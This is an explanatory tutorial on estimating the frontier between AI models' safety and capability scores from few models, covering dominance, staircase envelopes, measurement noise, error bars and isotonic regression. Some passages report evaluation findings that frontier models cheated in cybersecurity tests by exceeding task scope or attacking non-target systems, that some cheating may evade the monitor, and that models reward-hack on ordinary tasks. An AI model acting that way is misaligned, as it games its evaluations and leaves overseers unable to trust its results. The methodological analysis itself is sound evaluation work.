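# Estimating a safety–capability frontier from a handful of models

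## What a safety–capability frontier is and why few models make it hard to find

A safety–capability frontier is the best safety score attained, or attainable, at each level of an AI model's general capability. Researchers plot each model as a point, with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, and look for the frontier along the upper edge of the points. This edge is more useful than the middle for working out how much safety, if any, a developer must give up to make a model more capable, and for deciding whether a new model is safer than anything previously possible at its level of capability.

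Each model needs a capability score and a safety score, one for each axis. The capability score measures general ability and is usually an average over many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses such an average, while *PropensityBench* (2025) uses an existing rating, the LMArena Elo score, which is based on people's votes between pairs of answers. The safety score is the percentage of test runs in which a model did not do the unsafe thing, so higher is better. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports the percentage of safe responses, which ranges from 52.4 to 86.2 across its twenty models. Twenty is a large set for this kind of work, as *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) compares fifteen models and *AcademiClaw* (2026) compares six.

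One model dominates another when it is at least as good on both safety and capability and better on one of them. A dominated model cannot be on the frontier, since choosing another model in the set would improve one score without lowering the other.

The frontier f(c) is the highest true safety score that a model of capability c could have, given the methods developers now possess. It is hard to find because we can observe only the scores of existing models, and a better score may be possible. In the encyclopedia entry *Production Frontier*, the economist C. A. Knox Lovell compares the difficulty to knowing how fast a human can run a hundred metres. Nobody knows the limit, but anyone can see who has run fastest so far. Any estimate of f likewise starts from the best models observed.

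The correlation between safety and capability scores doesn't determine the frontier f, because it describes all the models rather than only the safest at each capability level. *PropensityBench* found only a weak relationship between models' Elo ratings and their propensity for unsafe acts, but the highest safety score at each rating could still fall steeply as ratings rise.

### The eight-model example

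The models below are invented, and so are their scores. Each had 200 test runs for safety.

| Model | Capability score | Safety score (%) | Safe runs out of 200 | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 96 | 192 | none |
| B | 28 | 90 | 180 | C |
| C | 35 | 93 | 186 | none |
| D | 42 | 81 | 162 | E |
| E | 50 | 84 | 168 | none |
| F | 62 | 70 | 140 | G |
| G | 66 | 80 | 160 | none |
| H | 75 | 62 | 124 | none |

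The quickest way to check the last column is to read upwards from H. Because no two models share a capability score, a model is undominated exactly when its safety score is higher than that of every more capable model. H is undominated because it is the most capable. G is undominated because its safety score of 80 is higher than H's 62, but F's 70 is lower than G's score. E's 84 is higher than every score below it in the table, and D's 81 is lower than E's. C's 93 is again higher than every score below it, B's 90 is lower than C's, and A has the highest safety score of all. The undominated models are therefore A, C, E, G and H.

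Some of these verdicts are fragile. B trails C by only six runs out of 200, and D trails E by the same margin, whereas F trails G by twenty. The standard error of a safety score (the typical size of its chance error) ranges from about 1.4 points for A to 3.4 for H, so repeating the tests could easily put B or D on the frontier but would be much less likely to put F there.

### Frontier, shortfall and noise

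Three things add up to a measured safety score. For model i, with measured safety Sᵢ and capability cᵢ,

Sᵢ = f(cᵢ) − uᵢ + vᵢ

Here uᵢ is the shortfall, which is how far the model's true safety score lies below the frontier. It is either zero or positive. The noise, vᵢ, is the difference between the measured score and the score that endless testing would give, and it can be positive or negative. It does not include bias from a badly designed test, because repeating the test would not remove that bias.

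Model D scored 81. If the frontier at capability 42 were known to be 88, the equation would fix vᵢ − uᵢ at −7 but would not determine vᵢ and uᵢ separately. D could have a shortfall of 7 and no noise, a shortfall of 4 and 3 points of bad luck, or a shortfall of 10 and 3 points of good luck. All three are plausible, because D's standard error is about 2.8 points. In practice the frontier value is also unknown, which leaves one equation with three unknowns.

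Other models help to locate f and to estimate how large shortfalls typically are, but they help much less in judging D itself. *On the Estimation of Technical Inefficiency in the Stochastic Frontier Production Function* (Jondrow, Lovell and colleagues, 1982) derives the likely range of a unit's shortfall given the sum of its shortfall and noise, and notes that the width of this range does not depend on the sample size. In its example of 111 American power plants, the 95% interval for the least efficient plant ran from about 27 to 47 percent inefficiency, and a thousand more plants would not have narrowed it much.

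Noise is easier to estimate in model tests than in power plant data, because an evaluator knows how many runs went into each score and can calculate the probable size of the noise from that, or run the test again. Quadrupling the number of runs halves the standard error, but no amount of testing reduces the shortfall.

### Where the problem comes from

Economists face the same problem when they estimate a factory's production frontier, which is the largest output, say of axles, that anyone could make from given amounts of inputs such as labour and steel. *Stochastic Frontier Analysis* (Kumbhakar and Lovell, 2000) recounts that for decades econometricians assumed firms already operated at this limit, fitted a curve through the middle of the data, and attributed every deviation to noise. The alternative was to allow that some firms are inefficient. In 1951, Tjalling Koopmans had defined a producer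 as efficient if it cannot make more of any output without making less of another or using more of some input. If we treat capability and safety as the two outputs and ignore inputs, an efficient model is one that is undominated.

Michael Farrell made the first measurements in 1957. *The Tale of Two Research Communities* (Førsund and Sarafoglou, 2003) reports that he considered frontiers drawn from engineering knowledge but chose observed best practice, which he represented as a surface of flat pieces fitted as tightly as possible around the data. He applied this method to American agriculture state by state, with four inputs and one output.

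A single freak observation can move a tight wrapping. In *Formulation and Estimation of Stochastic Frontier Production Function Models*, Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt (1977) criticized earlier frontiers for their extreme sensitivity to outliers and proposed the split into noise and shortfall set out above. In their example, a frontier without a noise term counts a farmer who loses a crop to drought as inefficient, when the farmer was merely unlucky. Meeusen and van den Broeck had published much the same idea a month earlier. This approach became stochastic frontier analysis, or SFA.

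A year later Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes (1978), in *Measuring the efficiency of decision making units*, adapted Farrell's wrapping to public bodies such as schools, whose outputs have no market price. They judged each school by the weighting of inputs and outputs that gave it the highest rating, and found that weighting by linear programming (a standard method for optimising under constraints). They called the technique data envelopment analysis, or DEA, and noted that it yields only "relative efficiency", a rating against the other schools in the data rather than against what a school could achieve. Deprins, Simar and Tulkens (1984), in *Measuring labor-efficiency in post offices*, reduced the assumptions further. Using Belgian postal data, they compared a smooth formula and a Farrell-style hull with a third method that assumes only disposability: whoever can produce a given output can also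 produce less of it, or use more inputs to produce the same amount. The region this method marks out is called the free disposal hull, or FDH.

Applying this to AI models requires two adjustments. The first is to treat the capability a developer gives up as the input. A factory's frontier rises because more steel allows more axles, but developers want both capability and safety, so we would expect the frontier between them to fall or stay flat. Counting lost capability as the input puts that frontier in the same form as the factory's. The second adjustment is to interpret shortfalls more cautiously. Economists compare factories that use the same inputs, but a safety–capability chart leaves out the developer's money, computing power and staff, so a large shortfall may reflect a small safety budget rather than a lack of skill.

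Most of the available estimators come from these traditions. The staircase envelope runs through the undominated models in flat steps and is the upper boundary of the FDH. The upper convex hull, the curve behind DEA, joins the outermost models with straight segments, which assumes that a blend of two attainable results is also attainable. SFA fits a smooth curve whose height above the points depends on assumptions about the distributions of noise and shortfall. A high-quantile curve leaves a chosen small share of the points above it, say 2%. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) takes a similar approach, fitting an S-shaped boundary to models' benchmark scores. Isotonic regression, the best-fitting curve that never changes direction, often appears alongside these methods, although it follows the average of the points rather than their edge.

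### Three troubles of a small sample

Measurement noise tends to make the frontier look higher than it is, because selecting the top scores favors lucky models as well as good ones. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If two models both have a true safety score of 80 and each gets 200 runs, each measured score is right on average, but the higher of the two averages about 81.6. With five such models, the highest averages about 83.3. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) studies this effect in rankings of language models and finds that a correction can reduce the inflation, but models with nearly tied scores remain hard to rank. In one of its examples, two models have true success rates of 50.0% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. The half-point gap is about a sixth of the standard error of the difference, so the worse model will score higher almost as often as the better one.

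Missing models lower the estimated frontier. If scores had no noise, the staircase could never lie above the true frontier, because each model on it would prove that its own score is attainable. It could easily lie below the true frontier wherever no developer had yet built the best possible model. *Frontier estimation and extreme value theory* (Daouia, Florens and Simar, 2010) shows how slowly this error shrinks as the sample grows, at a rate that depends on how crowded the region just under the frontier is. Halving the average error takes about four times as many units when they are plentiful right up to the frontier, and about eight times as many when they thin out steadily towards it. These large-sample results are only a rough guide at n = 8, but they suggest that an evaluator with eight models would need 32 or 64 to halve the error. DEA has a similar bias. In the simulations in *Axiomatic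 modeling of fixed proportion technologies* (2024), standard DEA approached the true frontier only as the sample grew, except when every unit was fully efficient, in which case it fitted perfectly at any sample size.

These two errors can't be counted on to cancel, because there is no reason for them to be the same size. *The Capability Frontier* (2026), which covers 21 language models and 16 benchmarks and sets quality against cost, treats them as opposing biases that both need correction. A single model's score understates what existing models can attain together, while naively combining many noisy results overstates it. More test runs reduce the noise but don't fill the gaps left by models that nobody has built. More models fill in the edge, but each one is also another chance for a lucky score, so with the number of runs fixed at 200, a staircase through ever more models would eventually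 rise above the true frontier.

The remaining problem is that the data don't show where the frontier runs between the models or beyond them. The frontier has a value at every capability score, but eight models provide evidence at only eight scores. *Frontier improvement in the DEA models* (2018) attributes a well-known defect of DEA to this mismatch between a continuous set and a finite number of units. The defect is that many inefficient units are compared with parts of the estimated frontier that are only weakly efficient, where one quantity could still improve without worsening the others. The shape of those parts depends more on the method than on the data.

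Every estimator has to give a value for the eight models' frontier at capability 58 and at capability 85. The score of 58 falls between E, at 50, and G, at 66, and the only model in that gap is F, which is dominated. The score of 85 is ten points above H, the most capable model, at 75. From E to G, the measured edge drops by a quarter of a point of safety for each point of capability, and from G to H it drops by two points. No model scores above 75, so the data don't show whether either rate continues.

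## Preparing the points: direction, scale, error bars and what counts as one model

Before fitting a curve, an analyst must decide which edge of the chart to follow, what units to put on the axes, how far to trust each point and how many separate models the points represent. With only eight models, these decisions can matter as much as the choice of estimator.

### Which edge to follow

Researchers use the word "frontier" for at least three different curves. The trade-off frontier gives, at each capability score c, the highest safety score among models that are at least that capable:

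T(c) = max{Sᵢ : cᵢ ≥ c}

Fewer models qualify as c rises, so T falls or stays level. A developer who needs a capability of at least 60 can read the highest available safety off the curve. In the eight-model example, it is 80, from G. The corners of the curve are the undominated models.

The capability-as-input frontier gives the highest safety score among models that are at most that capable:

R(c) = max{Sᵢ : cᵢ ≤ c}

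More models qualify as c rises, so R rises or stays level. This curve suits cases where capability helps safety, for instance when a model has to understand a chemistry question before it can recognise the danger in it. An analyst would use the curve to find how capable a model must be before it can reach a given safety score. In the eight-model example, the curve is flat at 96 because A is both the least capable model and the safest.

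The risk frontier runs along the opposite edge, through the models that are most capable and least safe. Concordia AI, whose monitoring platform tracks models from 15 developers, draws a "Risk Pareto Frontier" of this kind. A model is on it if no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score. A regulator could use it to find the models with the most capability and the weakest safeguards. In the example, H is the only model on this frontier.

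| Curve | Models compared at capability c | Score taken | Corners in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off frontier | At least as capable as c | Highest safety | A, C, E, G, H |
| Capability-as-input frontier | At most as capable as c | Highest safety | A |
| Risk frontier | At least as capable as c | Lowest safety | H |

The most capable model is always on both the trade-off frontier and the risk frontier, even though it is good to be on the first and bad to be on the second. Concordia AI found that most models on its risk frontier were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. It also found that reasoning models scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety. This largely explains why so many were on the risk frontier, because models that gain capability while their safety stays level move to the right-hand edge of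 the chart, where the two frontiers meet.

The number of corners on each curve depends on how the two scores move together. In the example, safety mostly falls as capability rises, so the trade-off frontier has many corners and the other curves have few. The reverse would be true if safety rose with capability. An analyst should therefore choose the curve that fits the question before looking at the points.

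Higher scores also have to mean better results on both axes. Many safety tests report failures, so lower scores are better. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reverses such measures before analysing them, for example by replacing the share of attacks that succeed with the share that fail. Counting only refusals creates a different problem, because a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) avoids this by averaging the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals.

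### The capability score and its scale

The distance between models' capability scores depends on how the benchmarks are combined. Ren and colleagues took 12 benchmarks for 26 chat models and rescaled each benchmark to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmarks along which the models differ most. This sum, which they used as the capability score, captured 70.8% of the variance. The scores they listed ranged from −7.56 for the small Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct.

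Zero on this scale is the average of the models included, so adding a model changes the scores of all the others. On a scale built from only eight models, one unusual model could noticeably change the spacing of the rest.

A current index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, draws on far more data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

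score = σ(a(C − D))

σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The parameter a sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which let them compare models that had no benchmark in common.

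The data determine this scale only up to a shift and a stretch, like the difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at high effort has 2.65. Shifting or stretching the scale changes these numbers but keeps every bend in the frontier.

Other changes of scale do alter the bends. Ho and colleagues also convert their index into the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Either measure would be a defensible horizontal axis, but task length grows exponentially with the index. On the index, o1-mini at high effort is just over halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while in task length it is only about 15% of the way.

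The vertical axis raises the same difficulty. Some analysts prefer to replace a safety score s, in percent, with its log-odds or logit, ln(s/(100 − s)), which spreads out scores close to 100. Consider three further invented models:

| Capability score | Safety score (%) | Log-odds of safe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.5 | 5.29 |
| 40 | 95 | 2.94 |
| 60 | 80 | 1.39 |

In percentages, a straight line between the outer two models passes through 89.75 at capability 40. The middle model is above it, so the frontier bends outward. In log-odds, the line passes through 3.34 and the middle model is below it, so the frontier bends inward. A convex hull keeps only the models at outward bends, so it includes the middle model in percentages but drops it in log-odds. Dominance is the same on both scales because converting percentages to log-odds preserves the models' order.

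In the eight-model example, C's safety score is about two percentage points above the line from A to G, but after this rescaling to log-odds it is slightly below the line, at 2.587 against 2.594.

Percentages suit an analyst who cares about the number of unsafe acts, because splitting requests evenly between two models gives the average of their percentages. Log-odds suit one who considers an improvement from 98% to 99%, which halves the failures, a bigger step than one from 60% to 61%. As with the direction, the analyst should choose the scale before drawing the chart.

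Another useful check is whether the safety and capability scores measure some of the same things. *PropensityBench* uses LMArena votes to measure capability, but Ren and colleagues treated them as a measure of alignment and found a 62.1% correlation with their own capability score. The current capability index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* includes one test that gives no credit for tasks in which the agent violates a guardrail, and another that rewards models for not making up answers. Such overlap raises the capability scores of well-behaved models, which makes safety and capability look more compatible than they are.

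### Error bars for the safety score

The standard error of a safety score follows from counting runs. Give each run a 1 if the model behaves safely and a 0 if it does not, and let p be the probability of safe behaviour. A single run then has variance p(1 − p). Variances of independent runs add up, so the number of safe runs out of n has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the number by n to get a share divides the variance by n², and the standard error is the square root of what remains:

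SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Nobody knows p exactly, so the measured share stands in for it. For A this gives √(0.96 × 0.04/200) = 0.0139, or 1.4 points.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score (%) | 96 | 90 | 93 | 81 | 84 | 70 | 80 | 62 |
| Standard error (points) | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

The standard error of the difference between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. F trails G by 10 points, more than twice the standard error of 4.3, but E leads G by only 4 points, with a standard error of 3.8. If G's true score is higher than E's, G dominates E, and E does not belong on the frontier.

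The formula doesn't work for perfect scores. It gives a standard error of zero for a model that was safe in all 200 runs, although the model's true failure rate could easily be 1%. When there are no failures in n runs, a common rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at 3/n, which is 1.5% here.

Data from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) show how little a ranking can mean. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cybersecurity tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters. An automated monitor looked for runs in which the model went outside the scope of the task or broke an explicit rule, for example by attacking a system that was not the target. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for five models and one count, 67 out of 475 runs for GPT-5.4. The other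 four rates also match whole numbers of runs out of 475, so the errors below assume 475 independent runs for each model.

| Model | Cheating rate (%) | Standard error (points) | Differs at the 5% level from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1 | 1.6 | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos Preview |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6 | 1.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1 | 1.3 | GPT-5.4 |
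| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8 | 1.2 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol |

Only three of the ten possible pairs differ by more than 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold. Making ten comparisons increases the probability that at least one pair will exceed this threshold by chance. The Bonferroni correction, which adjusts for this, raises the threshold to 2.8. Only GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview differ by more than that, with a gap of 3.1 standard errors. No model differs reliably from its neighbour in the ranking.

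AISI regards all five rates as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cheating. More runs would not correct this. AISI also warns that more capable models may find ways to cheat that are harder to detect. If they do, the missed cheating would inflate the safety scores of the most capable models the most, making the frontier look flatter than it is.

### Why repeated runs count for less

The formula assumes independent runs, but many evaluators run the same scenario several times. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. Each model's rate is an average over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five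 times.

With one variant per scenario, this would make 125 runs. Suppose a model always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24, so its rate is 4%. Every repeat gives the same result as the first run, so 125 runs hold no more information than 25. The standard error is 3.9 points with n = 25, but the formula would give 1.8 with n = 125.

Most cases fall between this extreme and full independence. If an evaluator runs each scenario k times, and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario, then

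SE² = (p(1 − p)/n) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With five repeats and ρ = 0.5, the last factor is 3, so 125 runs are equivalent to about 42 independent ones. If the 200 runs behind each score in the eight-model example were 40 scenarios repeated five times, with the same correlation, D's standard error would rise from 2.8 to 4.8 points.

Evaluators seldom publish ρ, but an analyst can work backwards from a published interval to an equivalent number of independent runs. Faisal gives Claude Opus 5.5 a cheating rate of 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. If this is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as 140 independent runs would produce. The actual number of runs was probably higher than 125, because 125 runs can't produce a rate of 4.1% (five cheating runs make 4.0% and six make 4.8%). This suggests that some scenarios had more than one variant. Whatever the actual number was, 140 is the number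 to use in later calculations.

How much the repeats help also depends on what the score is meant to represent. They reduce the error as the simple formula predicts if the score covers only behaviour in those 25 scenarios. If it is meant to represent behaviour in ordinary tasks generally, the 25 scenarios are a small sample, and writing new ones would help more than running the old ones again. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* supports this view, as it found models quite sensitive to simple changes of prompt, so rewording the same 25 scenarios could change the rates.

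If two models faced the same scenarios, the comparison between them is somewhat more reliable than their separate error bars suggest, because the analyst can subtract one model's result from the other's within each scenario. This removes the effect of some scenarios being more tempting than others.

### Error in the capability score

Capability scores have errors too, though charts often leave out the error bars. The Artificial Analysis index uses more than 5,000 questions and tasks, but it gives heavy weight to some small tests. A set of 70 scientific tasks makes up 15% of the index, as much as a set of 3,000 knowledge questions, and 40 physics problems make up 10%.

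In its October results, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 an overall score of 58 and listed its results on four tests that make up half of the index: 46% on coding, 59% on scientific tasks, 61% on physics problems and 68% on hard exam questions. Applying the binomial formula to each test and combining the errors by weight gives a standard error between 0.7 points, if every repeat counts as a new task, and 1.3 points, if repeats add no information, before counting the error from the other half of the index. GPT-6 Astra scored 57, so the order of the two leading models is far from certain, even after accounting for the tasks being the same.

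Ho and colleagues compute their error bars differently, by moving a model's capability away from its best estimate until the fit to the benchmark data worsens by 5%. The distance shows how tightly the data constrain the estimate, but it is not a standard error, and an analyst should not use it as one in the formulas above.

An error in capability moves a point sideways, and its effect depends on how steep the frontier is there. If the frontier changes by b points of safety for each point of capability, the combined error is roughly

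√(SE(safety)² + b² × SE(capability)²)

Suppose that capability scores in the eight-model example have a standard error of 2. This sideways error adds almost nothing on the shallow stretch from E to G, but on the steep stretch from G to H, where b is −2, it increases H's error from 3.4 to 5.3 points. Sideways errors can also change which models are undominated. G scores 4 points higher than F on capability, and with these errors there is about an 8% chance that F is actually more capable. In that case, G would not dominate F, and F would join the frontier.

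### What counts as one model

Many current models have an effort setting, which controls how long they work on a problem before answering. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the Artificial Analysis index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, at ten times the cost per task. That difference is nearly as large as the capability gap between D and G in the eight-model example. The safety and capability scores for each point should therefore come from the same effort setting.

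Safeguards outside the model also matter. For its safety index, Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) without separate safety filters. Each point on that chart therefore represents a model together with whatever safeguards a motivated attacker would meet, so the same open-weight model with a good filter would be a different point.

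One model can appear on a chart several times, once for each setting. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* at one time listed Claude Opus 5 in its top two places, at two effort settings. Each setting is a real option for users, so an analyst can include both when drawing an envelope, although each extra setting adds another chance of a lucky score. But the two settings are poor evidence of how much shortfalls vary, because the same training produced both and their shortfalls are probably similar.

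Distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model's answers, may inherit its safety behavior along with its skills. Sibling models from one developer often share training data and methods. If the shortfalls of m related models have correlation ρ, they carry about as much information about the typical shortfall as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) unrelated models. Four siblings with a correlation of 0.7 count as about 1.3 unrelated models.

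The right value of ρ is hard to guess. Gray Swan's reports on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol have the same date, and the two models' reward-hacking rates are almost the same, at 0.8% and 1.1%. Its reports on Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon are six days apart, but those models' rates are 18.6% and 8.0%. A shared name alone therefore doesn't justify treating two models as one.

An analyst can label each point with its family and redraw the frontier, leaving out one family at a time. If E and G were two settings of one model, leaving them out would bring D and F onto the frontier and lower its value at capability 60 from 80 to 70, so that part of the original frontier would depend on a single developer's work.

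### When the frontier shrinks to one or two points

Gray Swan's reward-hacking rates provide a test on real models. Subtracting a rate from 100% gives a safety score, so a rate of 0.8% becomes 99.2%, the share of runs in which the model did not cheat. Capability scores for the same models are harder to find. The Artificial Analysis index's October results include Claude Opus 5.5 but predate the GPT-6.2 models, so the table uses the scores of the nearest earlier versions. For the Gemini 4 family, the table pairs the range of rates that Faisal reports with the capability score of one member, Gemini 4 Argon.

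| Model | Safety score on reward hacking (%) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.9 | 58 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 99.2 | 57 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 98.9 | 55 (GPT-6.1 Sol) |
| Gemini 4 family | 80.5 to 92.0 | 50 (Gemini 4 Argon) |

On these figures, the trade-off frontier consists of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, whose capability scores differ by one point. If GPT-6.2 Astra is even slightly more capable than its predecessor, it may dominate Claude Opus 5.5, leaving only one model on the frontier. The capability scores are for high effort settings, so pairing them with Gray Swan's results also assumes that Gray Swan ran its tests at similar settings.

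Better capability data would probably not add many corners to the frontier. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest reward-hacking rate of all 20 models, so it dominates every less capable model, and only a more capable one can be on the frontier with it. Claude Fable 5.2 might be, but its 4.1% rate was the same as Claude Opus 5.5's, so whichever of those two is more capable would dominate the other. The same figures give more corners on the capability-as-input frontier, which rises from the Gemini 4 family through GPT-6.2 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra.

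A frontier with only one model on it can still be informative if that model's safety score is close to the ceiling. GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 99.2%, and no model can exceed 100%. If developers can always make a model less capable without making it less safe, they can reach about 99.2% at every capability level below Astra's. Apart from noise, any trade-off below that level can then change the score on this test by less than one percentage point. The frontier above that level remains almost entirely unknown.

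The result also depends on the test. Faisal reports that the ranking flips for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, and that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against these attacks. On that test, the same 20 models could have a trade-off frontier with several corners.

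## Staircase envelopes and isotonic regression

The trade-off frontier T(c), the highest safety score among models at least as capable as c, is also the simplest estimate of the true frontier f. On a chart, it is a staircase envelope that descends to the right. Isotonic regression also fits a descending staircase to the same points, but it estimates the average safety score at each capability level rather than the best.

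### Building the staircase

To draw the envelope, an analyst sorts the models from most to least capable and goes down the list, noting the highest safety score so far. This running maximum is the height of the staircase at each model.

| Model | Capability score | Safety score (%) | Highest so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 75 | 62 | 62 |
| G | 66 | 80 | 80 |
| F | 62 | 70 | 80 |
| E | 50 | 84 | 84 |
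| D | 42 | 81 | 84 |
| C | 35 | 93 | 93 |
| B | 28 | 90 | 93 |
| A | 20 | 96 | 96 |

The staircase has a height of 96 up to capability 20, 93 from 20 to 35, 84 from 35 to 50, 80 from 50 to 66, and 62 from 66 to 75, where it ends.

The staircase envelope assumes only free disposal, which means that if a pair of scores is attainable, so is any pair that is worse on both. G scored 80 for safety at capability 66, so under this assumption a developer could also produce a model that scores 79 for safety at capability 60. This is usually plausible, because the developer could make G answer some ordinary questions wrongly, which would lower its capability score without changing how it handles dangerous requests. The assumption is less plausible if "attainable" means attainable by training a smaller model, because a smaller model may miss a danger that G would recognise.

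### How far below the truth it lies without noise

Without noise, free disposal guarantees that the staircase never lies above f. The theory of the free disposal hull describes how far below f the staircase is likely to be.

At capability c, the staircase is too low by more than t points only if no model is both at least as capable as c and within t points of f(c). If f falls by b points of safety per point of capability, the empty region is a triangle t points high and t/b points wide, with an area of t²/(2b). Suppose that n models fall independently on the chart, with a probability d per unit of area just under the frontier. Then

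P(error > t) ≈ exp(−n d t²/(2b))

This is a Weibull distribution, a standard one for the gap between the largest value in a sample and a fixed upper limit. Because t appears squared, the typical error shrinks at the rate n^(−1/2). Daouia and colleagues prove a general version of this result in *Frontier estimation and extreme value theory* and check it on 2,000 simulated samples of 5,000 points under a straight frontier from 0 to 1. The staircase was too low by an average of 0.0127 at the top end, compared with 0.0125 from the formula.

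The errors are much larger with eight models. Suppose that models are equally likely to have any capability from 20 to 75 and any shortfall from 0 to 20 points, and that f falls by 0.6 points per point of capability, about the overall slope in the eight-model example. At capability 40, the staircase would be about 11 points too low on average with eight models and nearly 6 points too low with 32. If f were flat, the error with eight models would be only about 3.5 points, because every more capable model would be as good a test of what is attainable at 40 as a model with capability 40.

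Even a flat frontier tends to produce a sloping staircase, because the staircase's height depends only on H at the right-hand end but on all eight models at the left-hand end. With the same range of shortfalls, the staircase would be 10 points too low on average at H and about 2 points too low at A. Safety would therefore appear to fall by about 8 points as capability rose, although no trade-off existed.

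Daouia and colleagues also derive a correction for the downward error. The simplest form adds about 2.4 times the gap between the best and second-best scores among the models that qualify, because a wide gap at the top suggests a more distant edge. More general versions use scores further down the ranking. In their simulations, the correction removed nearly all of the error with about 300 qualifying points if they already knew how dense the points were near the edge. When they had to estimate this density from the data, the results were reasonable only with more than about 1,000 points. With eight models the correction is useless. At capability 62, the best two scores are G's 80 and F's 70, so the corrected frontier would be 104%.

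### Why noise breaks the guarantee

The guarantee depends on every plotted score being attainable. Simar (2003), in *How to Improve the Performances of DEA/FDH Estimators*, points out that this assumption fails when the data contain noise. A lucky model can score higher than any model could average over unlimited testing, and the running maximum then extends that inflated score to lower capabilities until it reaches a less capable model with a higher score.

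Noise also tilts the staircase in the same direction as missing models do. The winner's curse grows with the number of scores to choose from, which is one at H and eight at A. If all eight models had a true safety score of 80, the staircase would average 80 at H and 84 at A. A falling staircase alone is therefore not evidence of a trade-off. Estimating how much of its height is due to noise requires a separate correction.

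### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression handles noise by averaging. Yang and Barber (2017, *Contraction and uniform convergence of isotonic regression*) define it as the sequence of values that never falls and has the smallest sum of squared distances from the data. The trade-off frontier requires a sequence that never rises instead.

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds this sequence. *Adaptive Monotone Shrinkage for Regression* (2015), which traces the algorithm to Ayer and colleagues, describes the version for falling sequences. The analyst scans the scores from left to right until one is higher than the score before it, then replaces the two with their average. If that average is higher than the value to its left, the analyst adds that value to the pool and averages again. The analyst then continues to the right.

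On A to H, it runs as follows:

1. A's 96 and B's 90 are in order, but C's 93 is higher than B's 90. B and C both become 91.5, which is below A's 96.
2. D's 81 is below 91.5, but E's 84 is higher than D's 81. D and E both become 82.5, which is below 91.5.
3. F's 70 is below 82.5, but G's 80 is higher than F's 70. F and G both become 75, which is below 82.5.
4. H's 62 is below 75, so the algorithm stops.

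The fitted values are 96, 91.5, 91.5, 82.5, 82.5, 75, 75 and 62. One round of pooling was enough here. If G had scored 96, its average with F would have been 83, above the 82.5 for D and E, so all four models would have shared a value of 82.75.

Every model had 200 runs, so pooling two models means adding up their runs. Together, B and C had 366 safe runs out of 400, or 91.5%. As Yang and Barber note, the same procedure gives the maximum-likelihood fit for yes-or-no data, so no other falling curve makes the observed numbers of safe runs more probable. If the models had different numbers of runs, the analyst would weight each score by its number of runs.

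The resulting curve is not a frontier. C, E and G all lie above it, G by 5 points. Noise may explain some of that, but more data would not fix the problem. As evaluators tested more models more thoroughly, the curve would settle at the frontier minus the average shortfall at each capability. If models fell 10 points short on average, the curve would end up 10 points too low.

The isotonic fit would also converge slowly. Yang and Barber cite results showing that its typical error shrinks at the rate n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as many data points. They also derive a confidence band that is valid at any sample size. With eight models and 200 runs each, the 95% band extends about 13.5 points either side of H's fitted value of 62. This band covers the best falling fit to the models' true scores, not f itself.

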